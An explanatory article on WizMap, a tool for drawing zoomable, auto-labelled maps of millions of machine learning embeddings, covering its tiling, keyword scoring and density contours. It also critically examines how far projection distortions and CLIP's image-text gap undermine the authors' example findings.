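# WizMap: interactive maps of large machine learning embeddings

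## Embeddings and the difficulty of reading millions of them

WizMap is an open-source tool that displays machine learning embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts, images and other items, as a zoomable map in a web browser. It can show millions of embeddings and automatically labels regions of the map. Zijie J. Wang, Fred Hohman and Duen Horng (Polo) Chau built the tool and demonstrated it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Toronto in July 2023. *WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) describes it in the conference proceedings. Wang and Chau worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) and Hohman at Apple. Chau advised the other two during their doctorates, according to a 2025 Georgia Tech news story, *Thesis on Human-Centered AI Earns Honors from International Computing Organization*.

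### What an embedding is

CLIP is a model that turns both texts and images into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Wang's talk slides, *Democratizing Human-Centered AI with Web-Based Visual Explanation and Interactive Guidance*, give the example of a prompt for an image generator, "The minions having a lightsaber duel with the minions", and its picture. One of their lists begins with 0.35 and ends with 0.11, and the other begins with 0.36 and ends with 0.09. The lists are close because OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with captions so that matching pairs get similar lists. The version of CLIP in the WizMap paper produces 768 numbers per item. Using those numbers as coordinates makes each item a point in a 768-dimensional space, where items with similar lists are near each other.

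A person can learn almost nothing from the individual numbers in an embedding. In an ordinary table each column has a meaning, such as a person's age or the activity of a gene, but Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) point out in *Embedding Projector* that the columns of an embedding typically have none. The information is in the points' positions relative to one another, so people have to look at many embeddings together to learn anything.

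Wang and colleagues name two ways to obtain embeddings. A researcher can feed an item to a neural network that already performs some task, such as classifying images, and record the activations of one layer, which are the numbers its units output. Or the researcher can run a general-purpose model that produces embeddings directly, such as word2vec, which represents each word with 300 numbers, or CLIP, which handles texts and images. The choice usually depends on what the researcher wants to understand. Recorded activations reveal something about the network that produced them, while researchers more often run CLIP over a large collection of pictures to learn what the collection contains.

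Smilkov and colleagues informally interviewed engineers and researchers inside their own organisation, mostly Google, about what they wanted to see in embeddings. Many wanted to check a point's nearest neighbours. An engineer who builds song recommendations, for example, would like "Stairway to Heaven" to sit close to "Whole Lotta Love" and far from "Let It Go" from *Frozen*. Several wanted to see the overall shape of the data and its large clusters. Some researchers also wanted to find meaningful directions. Subtracting the point for "man" from the point for "woman", for instance, gives a direction that roughly corresponds to "female". Checking neighbours requires a close view, while judging overall shape requires a distant one. Most of the difficulty in displaying embeddings comes from trying to provide both.

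### From 768 dimensions to two

Showing embeddings on a two-dimensional screen requires a projection, a procedure that replaces each embedding's long list of numbers with two coordinates. Two coordinates cannot hold all the information in 768 numbers, so every projection method distorts some distances. The methods differ in which distances they are designed to preserve most accurately.

Principal component analysis (PCA), introduced in 1901, finds the directions along which the points spread out most and discards the others. This preserves the broad layout, but points that differ only in a discarded direction land on top of each other. PCA also gives the same picture every time. *Embedding Comparator* (2019), which presents a tool for comparing the embeddings of different models, uses PCA by default because it preserves the broad layout and because the people its developers interviewed had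 wanted repeatable results.

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-SNE, which favours small distances instead. It converts the distance between two points into a probability, roughly the chance that one would be picked as the other's neighbour, then moves the points on the map until the map's probabilities resemble the original ones. The probability is near zero whether two points are far apart or extremely far apart, so long distances hardly affect the layout. t-SNE also reduced its predecessor's tendency to crowd points together in the middle of the map.

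UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018), the method Wang and colleagues use in their own examples, works from a graph of neighbours. For each point, the algorithm finds the *k* nearest neighbours, with *k* chosen by the user, and measures their distances in a local unit based on how far away the *k*-th neighbour is, so that sparse and crowded neighbourhoods count equally. It then links the point to these neighbours with strengths between 0 and 1, and always gives the closest neighbour a strength of 1 so that no point is isolated. Because each point has its own unit of distance, the link between two points can have a different strength in each direction, and the algorithm merges these local links into a single graph.

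The last step is the layout. UMAP places the points in two dimensions, computes link strengths from their positions there, and shifts the points to make the two sets of strengths agree. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy. For a link with strength *v* in the data and *w* on the map, it is

*v* log(*v*/*w*) + (1 − *v*) log((1 − *v*)/(1 − *w*)),

summed over all pairs of points. The first term grows when strongly linked points end up far apart, and the second grows when unlinked points end up close together.

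McInnes and colleagues wrote that UMAP "arguably preserves more of the global structure" than t-SNE, and that it runs faster. Later writers have tended to omit the "arguably". For instance, *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) states that UMAP preserves global structure better.

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP all produce one horizontal and one vertical coordinate per item, and WizMap accepts coordinates from any of them. Users who already have a projection they like can therefore use it, but the map can be no more faithful than the coordinates it starts from.

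### Points or contours

Most tools before WizMap took the obvious approach of drawing a dot for each item at its two coordinates. The Embedding Projector, which Smilkov and colleagues released as a web application and as part of Google's TensorFlow software, lets users rotate and zoom a cloud of points in two or three dimensions. Clicking a point lists its nearest neighbours and their distances. Users can also isolate a group of points and run PCA or t-SNE on it alone, which often separates items that were crowded together in the full picture. One published example shows 35,000 phrases from emails.

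Later tools can display far more points. Deepscatter, a drawing library by Benjamin Schmidt, can display a billion stars in a browser. Schmidt explains that sending gigabytes of data to the user at once would be unreasonable, so the library fetches a region's individual points only when the user zooms into it. Its documentation links to maps of 5.5 million tweets and 20 million biomedical abstracts. Wang and colleagues put regl-scatterplot, a library by Fritz Lekschas, in the same class.

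By 2023 software could draw the points, although *Embedding Atlas (2025)* still reported "friction" over scale and data loading two years later. Reading the points remained difficult. The largest map in the WizMap paper contains 3.6 million embeddings, half of them prompts and half generated images. Looking at each one for a second would take a thousand hours. Wang and colleagues call point-by-point inspection "taxing or even implausible". In practice people hover over a few dots in each clump and guess at the rest. Dots also overlap in dense regions, so a region with ten thousand items can look much like one with a hundred thousand.

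A contour plot avoids the overprinting. It leaves out the dots and draws lines through places where the points are equally dense, as a hiking map draws lines through places of equal height. The picture stays about as simple for a million items as for a thousand, and a reader can compare two collections by laying one set of lines over the other. Wang and colleagues cite two projects that had used contours to summarise embeddings: a 2022 system by Rita Sevastjanova and colleagues for comparing adapted language models, and Angler, which Wang and Hohman had worked on. But a peak shows that many items lie in one place without showing what they are, and a small, odd group next to a large cluster can be hidden in the cluster's slope.

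### The Angler study

Wang and colleagues cite Angler's user study as a reason for WizMap's design. They write that the study found that contour plots "restrict users' exploration of an embedding's local structures" and that users would prefer more visual context.

Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *Angler* at Apple to help machine translation staff decide which weaknesses of a translation model to fix first. The staff do not speak all the languages their models handle, and professional translators are expensive, so they need a way to spot likely problems in advance. Angler collects sentences into sets that may cause problems, either because translations fail a simple automatic check (for example, a number changes between the English and the Spanish) or because the topic is rare in the training data. One of several views of each set is a zoomable scatter plot of its sentences, drawn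 over contour plots of all the training data and all the requests from users. In areas with many requests but little training data, the model has probably seen too few examples.

The study had seven participants who worked on machine translation at Apple: three engineers and four people in roles closer to user experience, such as design or product management. Each joined a video session of 45 minutes to an hour, got a tutorial, and thought aloud while working with data from the team's own English-to-Spanish model. They looked first at a set of mismatched numbers, then at a topic of their choice. Finally, they were asked how they would allocate a hypothetical budget of 2,000 sentences for human translators to evaluate. Most resisted giving figures, so Robertson and colleagues report the participants' reasoning but not their allocations.

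Robertson and colleagues' published results do not contain the finding about contour plots, or any participant's remark on contours. Their results on the embedding view are mostly encouraging. Participants used it to find clusters of user requests with little training data nearby, and formed more specific guesses about which subtopics needed work. They did ask for more context, such as the average score across all requests or a way to compare two sets side by side. Wang and Hohman may well have drawn on observations that are not in the Angler paper. Still, this is weak evidence for a general claim about contour plots. It comes from seven people at one company, Angler's display already had points as well as contours, and Robertson and colleagues say they were not testing whether their tool worked better than another.

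Other remarks in the study make a better case for something like WizMap. Two participants wanted to know how topics were distributed across all the training data and user requests, which a map with labelled regions would partly show. Participants also refused to rely on summaries alone. One engineer recalled data whose keywords suggested articles, but the examples turned out to be fraudulent messages. Another participant started reading a set and found a lot of spam. An overview without the underlying items would have misled both of them, and the engineer's experience suggests that region labels based on keywords can mislead, including WizMap's.

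Wang and colleagues wanted a single display that would give people an overview of millions of items and still let them inspect each one. A reader would start from the shape of the whole collection, zoom in on anything that looked interesting, and have some description of the surroundings at every step, down to the individual text or image.

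## How WizMap labels regions and draws the map

WizMap makes a labelled map from items that already have two coordinates each. A Python program divides the plane into squares in advance, chooses keywords or example items for each square, and estimates how densely the points lie. The browser then loads the results and draws them.

### Dividing the map into tiles

The squares, called tiles, form a quadtree, a data structure that Finkel and Bentley introduced in 1974. WizMap starts with one tile around all the points, cuts it into four equal tiles, cuts each of those into four, and so on. The starting tile is the root, and undivided tiles are leaves. Every point lies in exactly one leaf. The fifth round of cutting can produce 4⁵ = 1,024 tiles, each 1/32 as wide as the root.

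The quadtree in D3, a JavaScript library for drawing data, gives every distinct point its own leaf, so leaves are smaller and more numerous where points are crowded. A tile with one research paper hardly needs a summary, since a reader can just read the paper, and the useful summaries come from larger tiles.

WizMap works from the bottom of the tree up. It summarises each leaf, merges the smallest leaves into their parent tile, treats the parent as a new leaf, and repeats until only the root remains. Wang and colleagues chose this method because readers care about regions of different sizes, and the program cannot predict which ones.

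### Choosing keywords for a tile

For texts, a region summary is a short list of keywords. WizMap picks them with t-TF-IDF, a variant of TF-IDF, an old method for finding the words most characteristic of a document. The classic formula, as given in *BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022), multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a document by log(*N*/*df*), where *N* is the number of documents and *df* is the number that contain the word. WizMap joins all the texts in a tile into one document and scores its words against the other tiles. A word scores highly if it is frequent in this tile and missing from most others.

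A simplified formula shows how this works:

score = count × ln(tiles / tiles containing the word).

Suppose two parent tiles each have four leaf tiles. "Translation" occurs 10 times in each of the first parent's leaf tiles, and "German" occurs 8 times in one of them. Neither word occurs anywhere else.

| Tile | Word | Count | Tiles containing the word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf with "German" | translation | 10 | 4 of 8 | 10 × ln 2 = 6.9 |
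| Leaf with "German" | German | 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 × ln 8 = 16.6 |
| First parent | translation | 40 | 1 of 2 | 40 × ln 2 = 27.7 |
| First parent | German | 8 | 1 of 2 | 8 × ln 2 = 5.5 |

The small tile is labeled "German" because three other tiles also contain "translation". After the merge, both words occur in only one of the two tiles, so the label is "translation", the more frequent word. A reader would see "translation" from a distance and "German" after zooming in. A word that occurs in every tile, such as "the", scores zero because ln 1 = 0.

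The released software probably uses a slightly different formula. An app on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, contains code apparently copied from the WizMap library. The code imports scikit-learn's *TfidfTransformer*, a standard Python tool for this calculation. With its default settings, the tool replaces the logarithm with

ln((1 + tiles) / (1 + tiles containing the word)) + 1,

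and then rescales each tile's scores by a common factor, which does not change their order. The same words win in the example. But a word that occurs everywhere now keeps a score equal to its count before rescaling, so a hundred uses of "the" would beat both "German" and "translation". Good labels then depend on removing such words first. BERTopic's *Vectorizers*, a page of documentation for Grootendorst's software, shows the difference this makes. A topic with the keywords "game", "team", "games" and "he" becomes "game", "team", "games" and "players" after the software drops common English words and allows short phrases.

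### Tiles compared with BERTopic's clusters

Wang and colleagues write that their score resembles c-TF-IDF, the score used in BERTopic, a tool that sorts documents into topics. Both methods join many texts into one long document before scoring words, but BERTopic groups the texts by cluster and WizMap groups them by square.

The formulas may differ too. Grootendorst defines the score of a word in a cluster as

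count in the cluster × log(1 + *A* / count in all clusters),

where *A* is the average number of words per cluster. The code for BERTopic's *c-TF-IDF* also divides the first count by the total number of words in the cluster, so that large clusters do not get higher scores merely for being large.

This formula uses the total number of times a word occurs, not the number of clusters that contain it. Ordinary TF-IDF instead counts the tiles that contain the word, so a tile with one mention counts as much as a tile with a hundred. The difference matters most near the top of the quadtree, where there are few tiles and each holds a lot of text. If "translation" occurred just once in the second parent, its score in the first parent would fall from 27.7 to zero under the simplified formula but would barely change under c-TF-IDF.

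With the scikit-learn formula, which is less fragile, "translation" would fall from 56 to 40 and still rank first. But when nearly every word occurs in nearly every tile, all words get about the same weight and the keywords are mostly just the most frequent words, so WizMap's broadest labels are probably its least informative.

### Merging without rereading the texts

Counting words in millions of texts is slow, so the program does it only once. It stores the counts in a matrix with one row per tile and one column per word or short phrase. To merge tiles, it adds up the rows that belong to the same parent, and a single matrix multiplication can do this for a whole level. In the example, the multiplying matrix has one row for each parent and one column for each leaf:

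1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1

A 1 means the leaf belongs to that parent. Multiplying this matrix by the "translation" column, (10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0), gives (40, 0). The "German" column becomes (8, 0). The program can then count how many of the new tiles contain each word and recalculate the scores without going back to the texts.

Wang and colleagues report that summarising 1.8 million texts at three levels took about 55 seconds on a MacBook Pro, or roughly 33,000 texts per second. The texts were presumably the image prompts from their largest example, which has the same number. Prompts are short, and long documents would take longer to count. The timing excludes computing and projecting the embeddings, which the user must do first, and Wang and colleagues do not report how long those steps took.

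For images and other items without text, WizMap summarises a tile by showing the items closest to the average position of the tile's embeddings (the centroid). If the images come with captions or prompts, the user can label the map with those instead.

### Sensitivity to tile size

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "sensitive to tile size selection". This is because the program cuts the map at fixed places, regardless of what is there.

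Suppose a cluster of papers about translation lies at the exact centre of the map. The first cut splits it across four tiles, and it stays split at every level below the root, even if it is tiny. The words the papers share score lower because they appear in four tiles, so the labels tend to consist of words peculiar to each quarter. A reader could easily miss that the four quarters are a single cluster.

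A square tile can also put separate clusters under one label. If a tile contains one cluster about speech recognition and another about summarising news, its keywords may include both "speech" and "summary", and a reader might conclude that the papers are about summarising speech. If one cluster is much bigger than the other, the label may omit the smaller one.

Images have a similar problem. Grootendorst objects to topic models that describe a cluster by the words nearest its centre, because clusters are not always round. The objection is stronger for a square tile, which may not contain a cluster at all. If a tile contains two groups of pictures, the average can fall between them, and the picture closest to it may be typical of neither group.

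Larger tiles split fewer clusters but join more of them, and smaller tiles do the opposite, so no single size works everywhere. Having several levels helps because zooming in may separate two joined clusters, but it doesn't help with the cluster at the centre.

The position of the cuts is also somewhat arbitrary. UMAP's layout step depends only on the distances between points, and rotating the map doesn't change them. A rotated map is therefore just as faithful as the original, but its tiles contain different items and can have different labels. A few outliers can also enlarge the starting square, which moves every cut. Wang and colleagues suggest that future tools could summarise clusters instead of tiles, as BERTopic already does with groups it finds by density.

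### Drawing the density of points

The contour plot does not use the tiles. It comes from kernel density estimation (KDE), which places a small bump on every point and adds up the bumps. WizMap uses Gaussian bumps, which have the shape of a bell curve. For *n* points *x*₁ to *x*ₙ on the map, the density at a place *x* is

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ (1/(2π*h*²)) exp(−‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖² / (2*h*²)).

Here ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖ is the distance from *x* to the point *x*ᵢ, and the bandwidth *h* sets the width of the bumps. Narrow bumps give almost every point its own peak, while wide ones blur the whole map into one hill. WizMap uses Silverman's rule, a standard formula that in two dimensions shrinks the width in proportion to *n*^(−1/6), where *n* is the number of points. A thousand times as many points therefore makes the bumps only about three times narrower. Silverman derived the rule for data with a single bell-shaped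 peak, so on maps with many clusters it can smooth too much and hide even more of the small clusters beside large ones.

The program calculates the density at 40,000 places, the points of a 200×200 grid that spans the map. For 1.8 million points, a direct calculation would add up 72 billion bumps. Wang and colleagues chose this grid size to balance calculation time against detail, and users can change it. D3 can turn such a grid into contour polygons, each enclosing the places where the density is above some value.

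The contours don't show anything much smaller than 1/200 of the map's width, and zooming in on them adds no detail. Seeing smaller features requires the scatter plot.

### Labels, zoom and controls

WizMap automatically labels the densest areas of the map. It finds the geometric centre of the polygon enclosing each area and shows the summary of a nearby tile there. The label usually falls among many items, but this works less well for a crescent-shaped cluster, whose centre can lie outside the cluster. Readers can get a summary of any other area by moving the cursor there, which shows the closest tile's keywords.

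WizMap shows summaries of large tiles when the reader is zoomed out, and switches to smaller tiles further down the quadtree as the reader zooms in. Each level down halves the width of a tile, so moving down one level whenever the magnification doubles would keep the tiles about the same size on the screen. WizMap computes the summaries in advance, so the browser only has to look them up. Once the reader zooms past the smallest summarised tiles, the labels cannot get any more specific.

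The map initially shows all three layers (contours, labels and points), and users can hide or show each one with buttons in a control panel. Hovering over a point shows the original item, such as a paper's abstract. Users can also colour the points by category.

A search panel finds texts that contain given words, lists them, and highlights their points on the map. It uses FlexSearch, a JavaScript library for searching text. The search does not use the embeddings, so someone who types "car" would not find a text that only mentions an "automobile". But a reader can look for related texts that use other words among the points near the highlighted ones.

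If the items have dates, a slider steps through them, and a play button animates the sequence. WizMap calculates a separate density for each period, such as a year, and draws that period's items in one colour over the distribution of all items in another. Because the KDE formula divides by *n*, a density surface shows how a period's items are spread over the map, but not how many there were. A topic's peak can therefore shrink while its number of items grows, if other topics grow faster.

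WizMap can draw one group of embeddings over another on the same map, in a different colour. Wang and colleagues use this to compare prompts with the images made from them. The overlay makes large differences easy to see, but they note that showing the groups side by side or drawing the differences directly may work better for small areas.

### Running in the browser

Wang and colleagues wanted people to use WizMap without setting up a server, so everything after the Python step runs in a web page on the user's own computer. Three browser technologies make this practical. WebGL lets the page draw points with the graphics processor, which can handle many of them at once. Web Workers load data in the background so the page can keep responding to the mouse. The Streams API lets the page process a file piece by piece as it arrives.

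WizMap's data file uses newline-delimited JSON, a version of the common text format JSON in which every line is a complete record. This lets the page draw the first points while the rest are still loading. An ordinary JSON file is one large structure, which programs usually read to the end before using any of it.

Streaming shortens the wait for the first points but does not make the download smaller. The data file for Wang and colleagues' example map of 25,000 IMDB film reviews, stored in xiaohk's *embeddings* collection on Hugging Face, is 34.3 megabytes, or about 1.4 kilobytes per review. At that rate, a million reviews would need about 1.4 gigabytes. Shorter texts need less, which partly explains why a map of millions of prompts is feasible.

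### Making a map with the current library

Once the embeddings are projected, the user installs the WizMap library for Python. According to its current package page, two function calls then produce two JSON files. The paper and the instructions for an early release describe three files, one each for the summaries, the densities and the original data. Judging by the file names in the IMDB example, one file now holds the data and the other holds everything computed for the map, which takes up 1.59 megabytes in that example.

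Users can open the map in a computational notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, by calling wizmap.visualize(), which displays the map below the code. They can also put the two files online, click a folder icon in the public WizMap demo, and enter the files' addresses.

The user can then send others the page's web address. In the project's example, that address contains the locations of both data files, and anyone who opens the link downloads the files from there. This makes public data easy to share. The lack of a WizMap server helps with confidential data, but the user still has to store the files somewhere only colleagues can reach.

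## What the authors propose to learn from the maps, and how far the maps support it

Wang and colleagues illustrate WizMap with two invented users who explore real data. Helen, a historian of science, wants to know how research on computers and language has changed. Bob, a machine learning researcher, is looking for weaknesses in an image-generating model. Helen's map supports most of her conclusions reasonably well, but Bob's supports his main one only weakly.

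### Four decades of language research

Helen downloads the records of the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, and keeps the 63,000 that have abstracts. She joins each title to its abstract and uses the language model MPNet to turn the combined text into an embedding of 768 numbers. UMAP reduces these to two coordinates. The online map that Wang and colleagues link to uses a different embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so its layout may not match the pictures in the paper.

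The labels show translation papers at the top right, with summarisation and medical texts lower down. Helen searches for "dialogue" and finds the matching papers in one cluster. This is a reasonable test of the map, since the search doesn't use the embeddings. She then animates the map from 1980 to 2022. Grammar research fades, question answering grows, and small clusters for sarcasm, humour and hate speech appear in recent years. Helen decides to write an essay about these trends.

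The trends are plausible, but they show each topic's share of a year's papers, not the number of papers. The map also leaves out papers without abstracts. If those are mostly old, the map is less complete for the early years than for the later ones.

Helen could check the decline in grammar research without a map by counting the share of each year's abstracts that mention grammar or parsing. The map is more useful for the small clusters. She might never have thought to count mentions of "sarcasm" if she hadn't seen it on the map.

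### Prompts and pictures

Bob studies Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written prompts. His data come from DiffusionDB, a collection Wang and Chau had built with other colleagues. They gathered 14 million images and 1.8 million different prompts from the model's official server on Discord, a chat platform where users typed prompts to a bot (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022, *DiffusionDB*).

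Bob runs CLIP on 1.8 million prompts and 1.8 million images, projects the embeddings with UMAP and labels the map with keywords from the prompts. He hides the images at first and sees two large groups of prompts, one about art and one about photography. The photography group contains two smaller clusters. After hovering over a few points, he realises that one is mostly about objects and the other about celebrities.

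Bob then lays the images over the prompts in a second colour. The "movie" cluster is thinner among the images, which also form a dense "art portrait" cluster that the prompts don't have. He guesses that Stable Diffusion has trouble with photorealistic human faces, and he plans to use his findings to improve his training data.

Before WizMap, Wang and colleagues had already reported this finding in the DiffusionDB paper, where a "portrait" cluster replaced the "movie" cluster, and had suggested the same explanation as "one hypothesis". Both papers cite Ali Borji's 2022 comparison of generated faces. The idea that image models struggle with faces therefore didn't come from the map alone.

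### Maps of data and maps of a model

Helen's map shows abstracts as MPNet represents them, and Bob's shows prompts and pictures as CLIP represents them. That is fine for Helen, who is studying papers. But Bob wants to learn about Stable Diffusion, and his map shows only the model's inputs and outputs, not its inner workings. The prompts bring him slightly closer, because Stable Diffusion processes them with the same CLIP text encoder, but a problem with faces would probably arise later, while the model is making the picture.

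WizMap could display data from inside a model, though Wang and colleagues don't demonstrate this use. A researcher could record the activations of one layer of Stable Diffusion while it generates thousands of portraits, project them into two dimensions, and colour each point by whether people find the face realistic. If the unrealistic faces gathered in one area, the researcher would have a clue about what happens inside the model when it fails.

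In a 2024 talk, Wang cited a 2022 red teaming study by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic as another example of how machine learning researchers use embeddings. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. A map of such attempts could group them by theme, and colouring the successful ones could help a company decide what to fix first. But the map would not explain why those attempts succeeded.

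The embedding model also affects what a reader sees. Wang and colleagues warn that embeddings contain societal biases, and that bad actors could sabotage a model's predictions with inputs whose embeddings are associated with gender or racial bias. More commonly, readers may mistake the embedding model's biases for patterns in the data. If a model puts nursing close to women, job adverts for nurses may appear beside adverts that mention women, even if no nursing advert mentions them. One simple check is to embed the same data with a second model, since a pattern that appears on only one of the two maps may well come from the embedding model.

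### What the projection distorts

UMAP also adds distortions. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how often researchers draw conclusions that these projections can't support. They searched visualisation journals and conferences for papers published since 2008, found 312 and kept 136. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Two coders sorted the papers' uses of projections into seven tasks, and the team compared these with earlier tests of what each method does well.

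The table applies their seven tasks to WizMap's two examples.

| Task | Is UMAP suitable? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding similar items | Yes | Reading the papers next to one on sarcasm |
| Finding outliers | Yes | Spotting a prompt far from every cluster |
| Finding clusters | Yes | Noticing a group of celebrity prompts |
| Comparing distances between items | No | Judging which of two distant papers is less like a third |
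| Judging how separate labelled classes are | No | Measuring how different prompts are from images |
| Comparing distances between clusters | No | Concluding that art prompts are very unlike photography prompts |
| Comparing the density of clusters | No | Concluding that celebrity prompts vary less than object prompts |

Jeon and colleagues found that researchers often used t-SNE and UMAP for the unsuitable tasks too, and that 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. They also interviewed 12 people who use projections in their work and eight experts on the methods. One of the 12 said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Eight of the 12 had adjusted the settings by hand to make the picture attractive or easy to interpret.

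These results don't show that the papers' conclusions were wrong. Jeon and colleagues judged suitability mainly by the choice of method because almost none of the papers reported their settings, which can also matter a lot. By the same standard, about half the uses of PCA were also misuses.

The distortions follow from how UMAP works. It tries to keep neighbours together and push other points apart, so the distance between two clusters on the map is a poor measure of how different they are. UMAP also measures distance in local units, which hides differences in density. If neighbours are typically 0.1 apart in one cluster and 0.5 apart in another, the two clusters look about equally tight in local units and can end up equally dense on the map. Cluster boundaries may be unreliable too. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that t-SNE can misstate how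 strongly the data cluster.

Bob notices that the art and photography prompts are far apart, and isn't surprised. In the DiffusionDB paper, Wang and colleagues go further, writing that this distance suggests the two kinds of prompt have distinct meanings. The meanings probably are distinct, but distance on the map is poor evidence for that. The same paper states that UMAP preserves global structure better than PCA, but Jeon and colleagues concluded the opposite from later tests. A better check would use the original 768 dimensions, comparing the average distance between art and photography prompts with the average distance within each group.

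UMAP's settings also affect the map. Helen adjusts them until the points are well spread out, and the DiffusionDB team searched for settings that did the same. A spread-out map is easier to read but isn't necessarily more faithful. The random starting positions can also change a layout. In *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions* (2024), Atzberger, Cech and colleagues generated 38,941 layouts from three collections of texts to measure the effects of settings, small changes to the texts and randomness. A WizMap user could run a small test of this kind by drawing the map several times and trusting only the features that persist. WizMap also accepts coordinates from densMAP, a variant of UMAP that preserves density better.

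Comparing two groups in the same area of a map is safer than comparing two areas. If UMAP stretches the "movie" area to twice its size, the densities of prompts and images there both halve, so their ratio stays the same. Stretching therefore can't explain why Bob's "movie" cluster is sparser among the images than among the prompts, and it doesn't affect Helen's comparison between years either. But these comparisons work only if UMAP put the points in the right places, and there is good reason to doubt that it did so for the images.

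### Other explanations for the missing "movie" images

CLIP puts images and texts in two completely separate regions of its embedding space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found this in *Mind the Gap* when they ran CLIP on 5,000 photographs with captions. The average image embedding was 0.82 away from the average text embedding, which is a large distance because all of CLIP's embeddings have length 1 and no two can be more than 2 apart.

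Liang and colleagues trace the gap to CLIP's two networks, one for images and one for texts. Even before training, each network's outputs lie in a narrow cone, and different random starting weights give different cones. Training then rewards CLIP for placing a picture closer to its own caption than to other captions, which it can do without closing the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap more to the training objective and the high number of dimensions. The gap's existence is not in dispute, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as common in models like CLIP.

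DiffusionDB seems to have the same gap. Wang and colleagues measured an average cosine distance of 0.71 between prompts and their images, or a cosine similarity of 0.29 (1 is the same direction and 0 is a right angle). In different data, Liang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.47 between any two images and 0.51 between any two captions. The comparison is rough, but by this measure a prompt is probably less similar to its own image than to another random prompt.

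Bob's prompts and images overlap on the map, probably because Wang and colleagues fitted UMAP to the prompts alone and added the images afterwards. They did this for the DiffusionDB map, though they don't say how they made the one in the WizMap paper. Fitting UMAP to the prompts and images together would probably have produced two separate groups, as in Liang and colleagues' UMAP plots.

To add a new item, UMAP finds its nearest neighbours among the items already on the map. R Project's *umap transform*, a documentation page for an R version of UMAP, describes an option that starts the new item at a weighted average of those neighbours' positions. An image therefore tends to land among the prompts, even though CLIP places it somewhere else.

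The documentation for the Python version, umap-learn, shows how this can go wrong. The example in *Transforming New Data with Parametric UMAP* fits UMAP to handwritten digits without any 2s, then adds digits that include 2s. Many of the 2s land on other digits' clusters, and some are scattered between clusters. Like those 2s, all of Bob's images are of a kind that UMAP was not fitted to.

The gap could produce Bob's result even if Stable Diffusion had made no mistakes. Suppose that along one direction in CLIP's space, the movie prompts are at 0, the portrait prompts are at 3, and CLIP shifts every image by 2. A perfect picture of a movie scene would then be at 2, closer to the portrait prompts than to the movie prompts. UMAP would put it among the portraits, and the "movie" cluster would empty out.

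The sampling could also explain the difference between prompts and images. The DiffusionDB map counts each prompt once, but its 2 million images are a random sample from 14 million, which included nearly eight images per prompt on average. If people ran 100 movie prompts four times each and 100 portrait prompts 12 times each, portraits would make up half the prompts and three quarters of the images. This explanation doesn't apply to the WizMap version if its 1.8 million images are one per prompt, but Wang and colleagues don't say whether they are. They suspect that the Discord users were mostly AI art enthusiasts, which would limit how far any finding applies to other people but wouldn't explain a difference between prompts and images from the same users.

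Or perhaps nothing went wrong. A prompt might name a film, an actor and a brand of camera, and the picture might correctly show the actor's face. CLIP could reasonably represent the text as being about movies and the picture as a portrait.

### Testing the guess

Bob goes straight from the map to his training data, without first testing what he noticed. He could say that maps are for suggesting hypotheses, and that he only has a hypothesis. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) recommends using maps this way, but it also advises researchers to validate experimentally whatever they notice in a UMAP plot. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reviewed work in biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that researchers frequently use projections to confirm ideas as well as to find them.

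Wang and colleagues did run one check on DiffusionDB in the original space. They picked out 13,411 pairs in which the image was unusually far from its prompt, and looked for causes. Odd settings explained many of them. One user who asked for Superman got a bowl of soup after entering a negative value for the setting that controls how closely the image follows the prompt. About 1,100 of the pairs had nearly normal settings, and most of their prompts were very short, not in English or mainly emojis.

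Faces don't appear among the causes, but this is weak evidence against Bob's guess. A badly drawn face is still recognisable as a face, so CLIP may embed it close to its prompt. Wang and colleagues note that the distance doesn't measure the quality of an image.

Bob's overlay compares only the totals, but DiffusionDB records which prompt produced which image. He could start by taking the prompts in the "movie" cluster and checking where their images appear on the map. If most of those images are in the same area, the extra portraits must have come from other prompts.

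He could then compare images only with images, which avoids the gap. For each picture from a movie prompt, he would find the closest matches, in 768 dimensions, among real photographs and real paintings. He would do the same for genuine film stills as a baseline. If Stable Diffusion's pictures were closest to paintings much more often than the stills were, that would suggest a problem with photorealism. He could also put the stills and their captions through the same mapping procedure. If the stills drifted from "movie" to "portrait" too, Stable Diffusion would not be the cause. He would still need people to judge the faces, because none of this directly measures whether a face looks real.

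*AKRMap* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a design better suited to Bob's question. The researchers gave about 590,000 captions to both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and another image model, Infinity, scored each picture with a model that predicts human preferences, and mapped the difference in scores. In one area with a large difference, which contained sports prompts, Stable Diffusion often drew human figures poorly or produced black-and-white photographs. This fits Bob's guess only loosely, because it concerns whole figures and a later version of the model.

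Ye and colleagues also found that ordinary projections are unreliable for mapping such scores. UMAP and t-SNE often put good and bad images in the same place, where a contour map shows their average score. The team's method takes the scores into account when it positions the points, which reduced the error on unseen images by about 43% compared with t-SNE.

### The missing user study

Wang and colleagues report no user study of WizMap. They invite other researchers to observe machine learning researchers and domain experts using it, to find out whether moving between levels of detail helps. In the 2024 talk, Wang presented user studies of two other tools. The study of CNN Explainer, which teaches beginners about neural networks, had 16 participants, and the study of GAM Changer, which lets people edit certain models, had seven.

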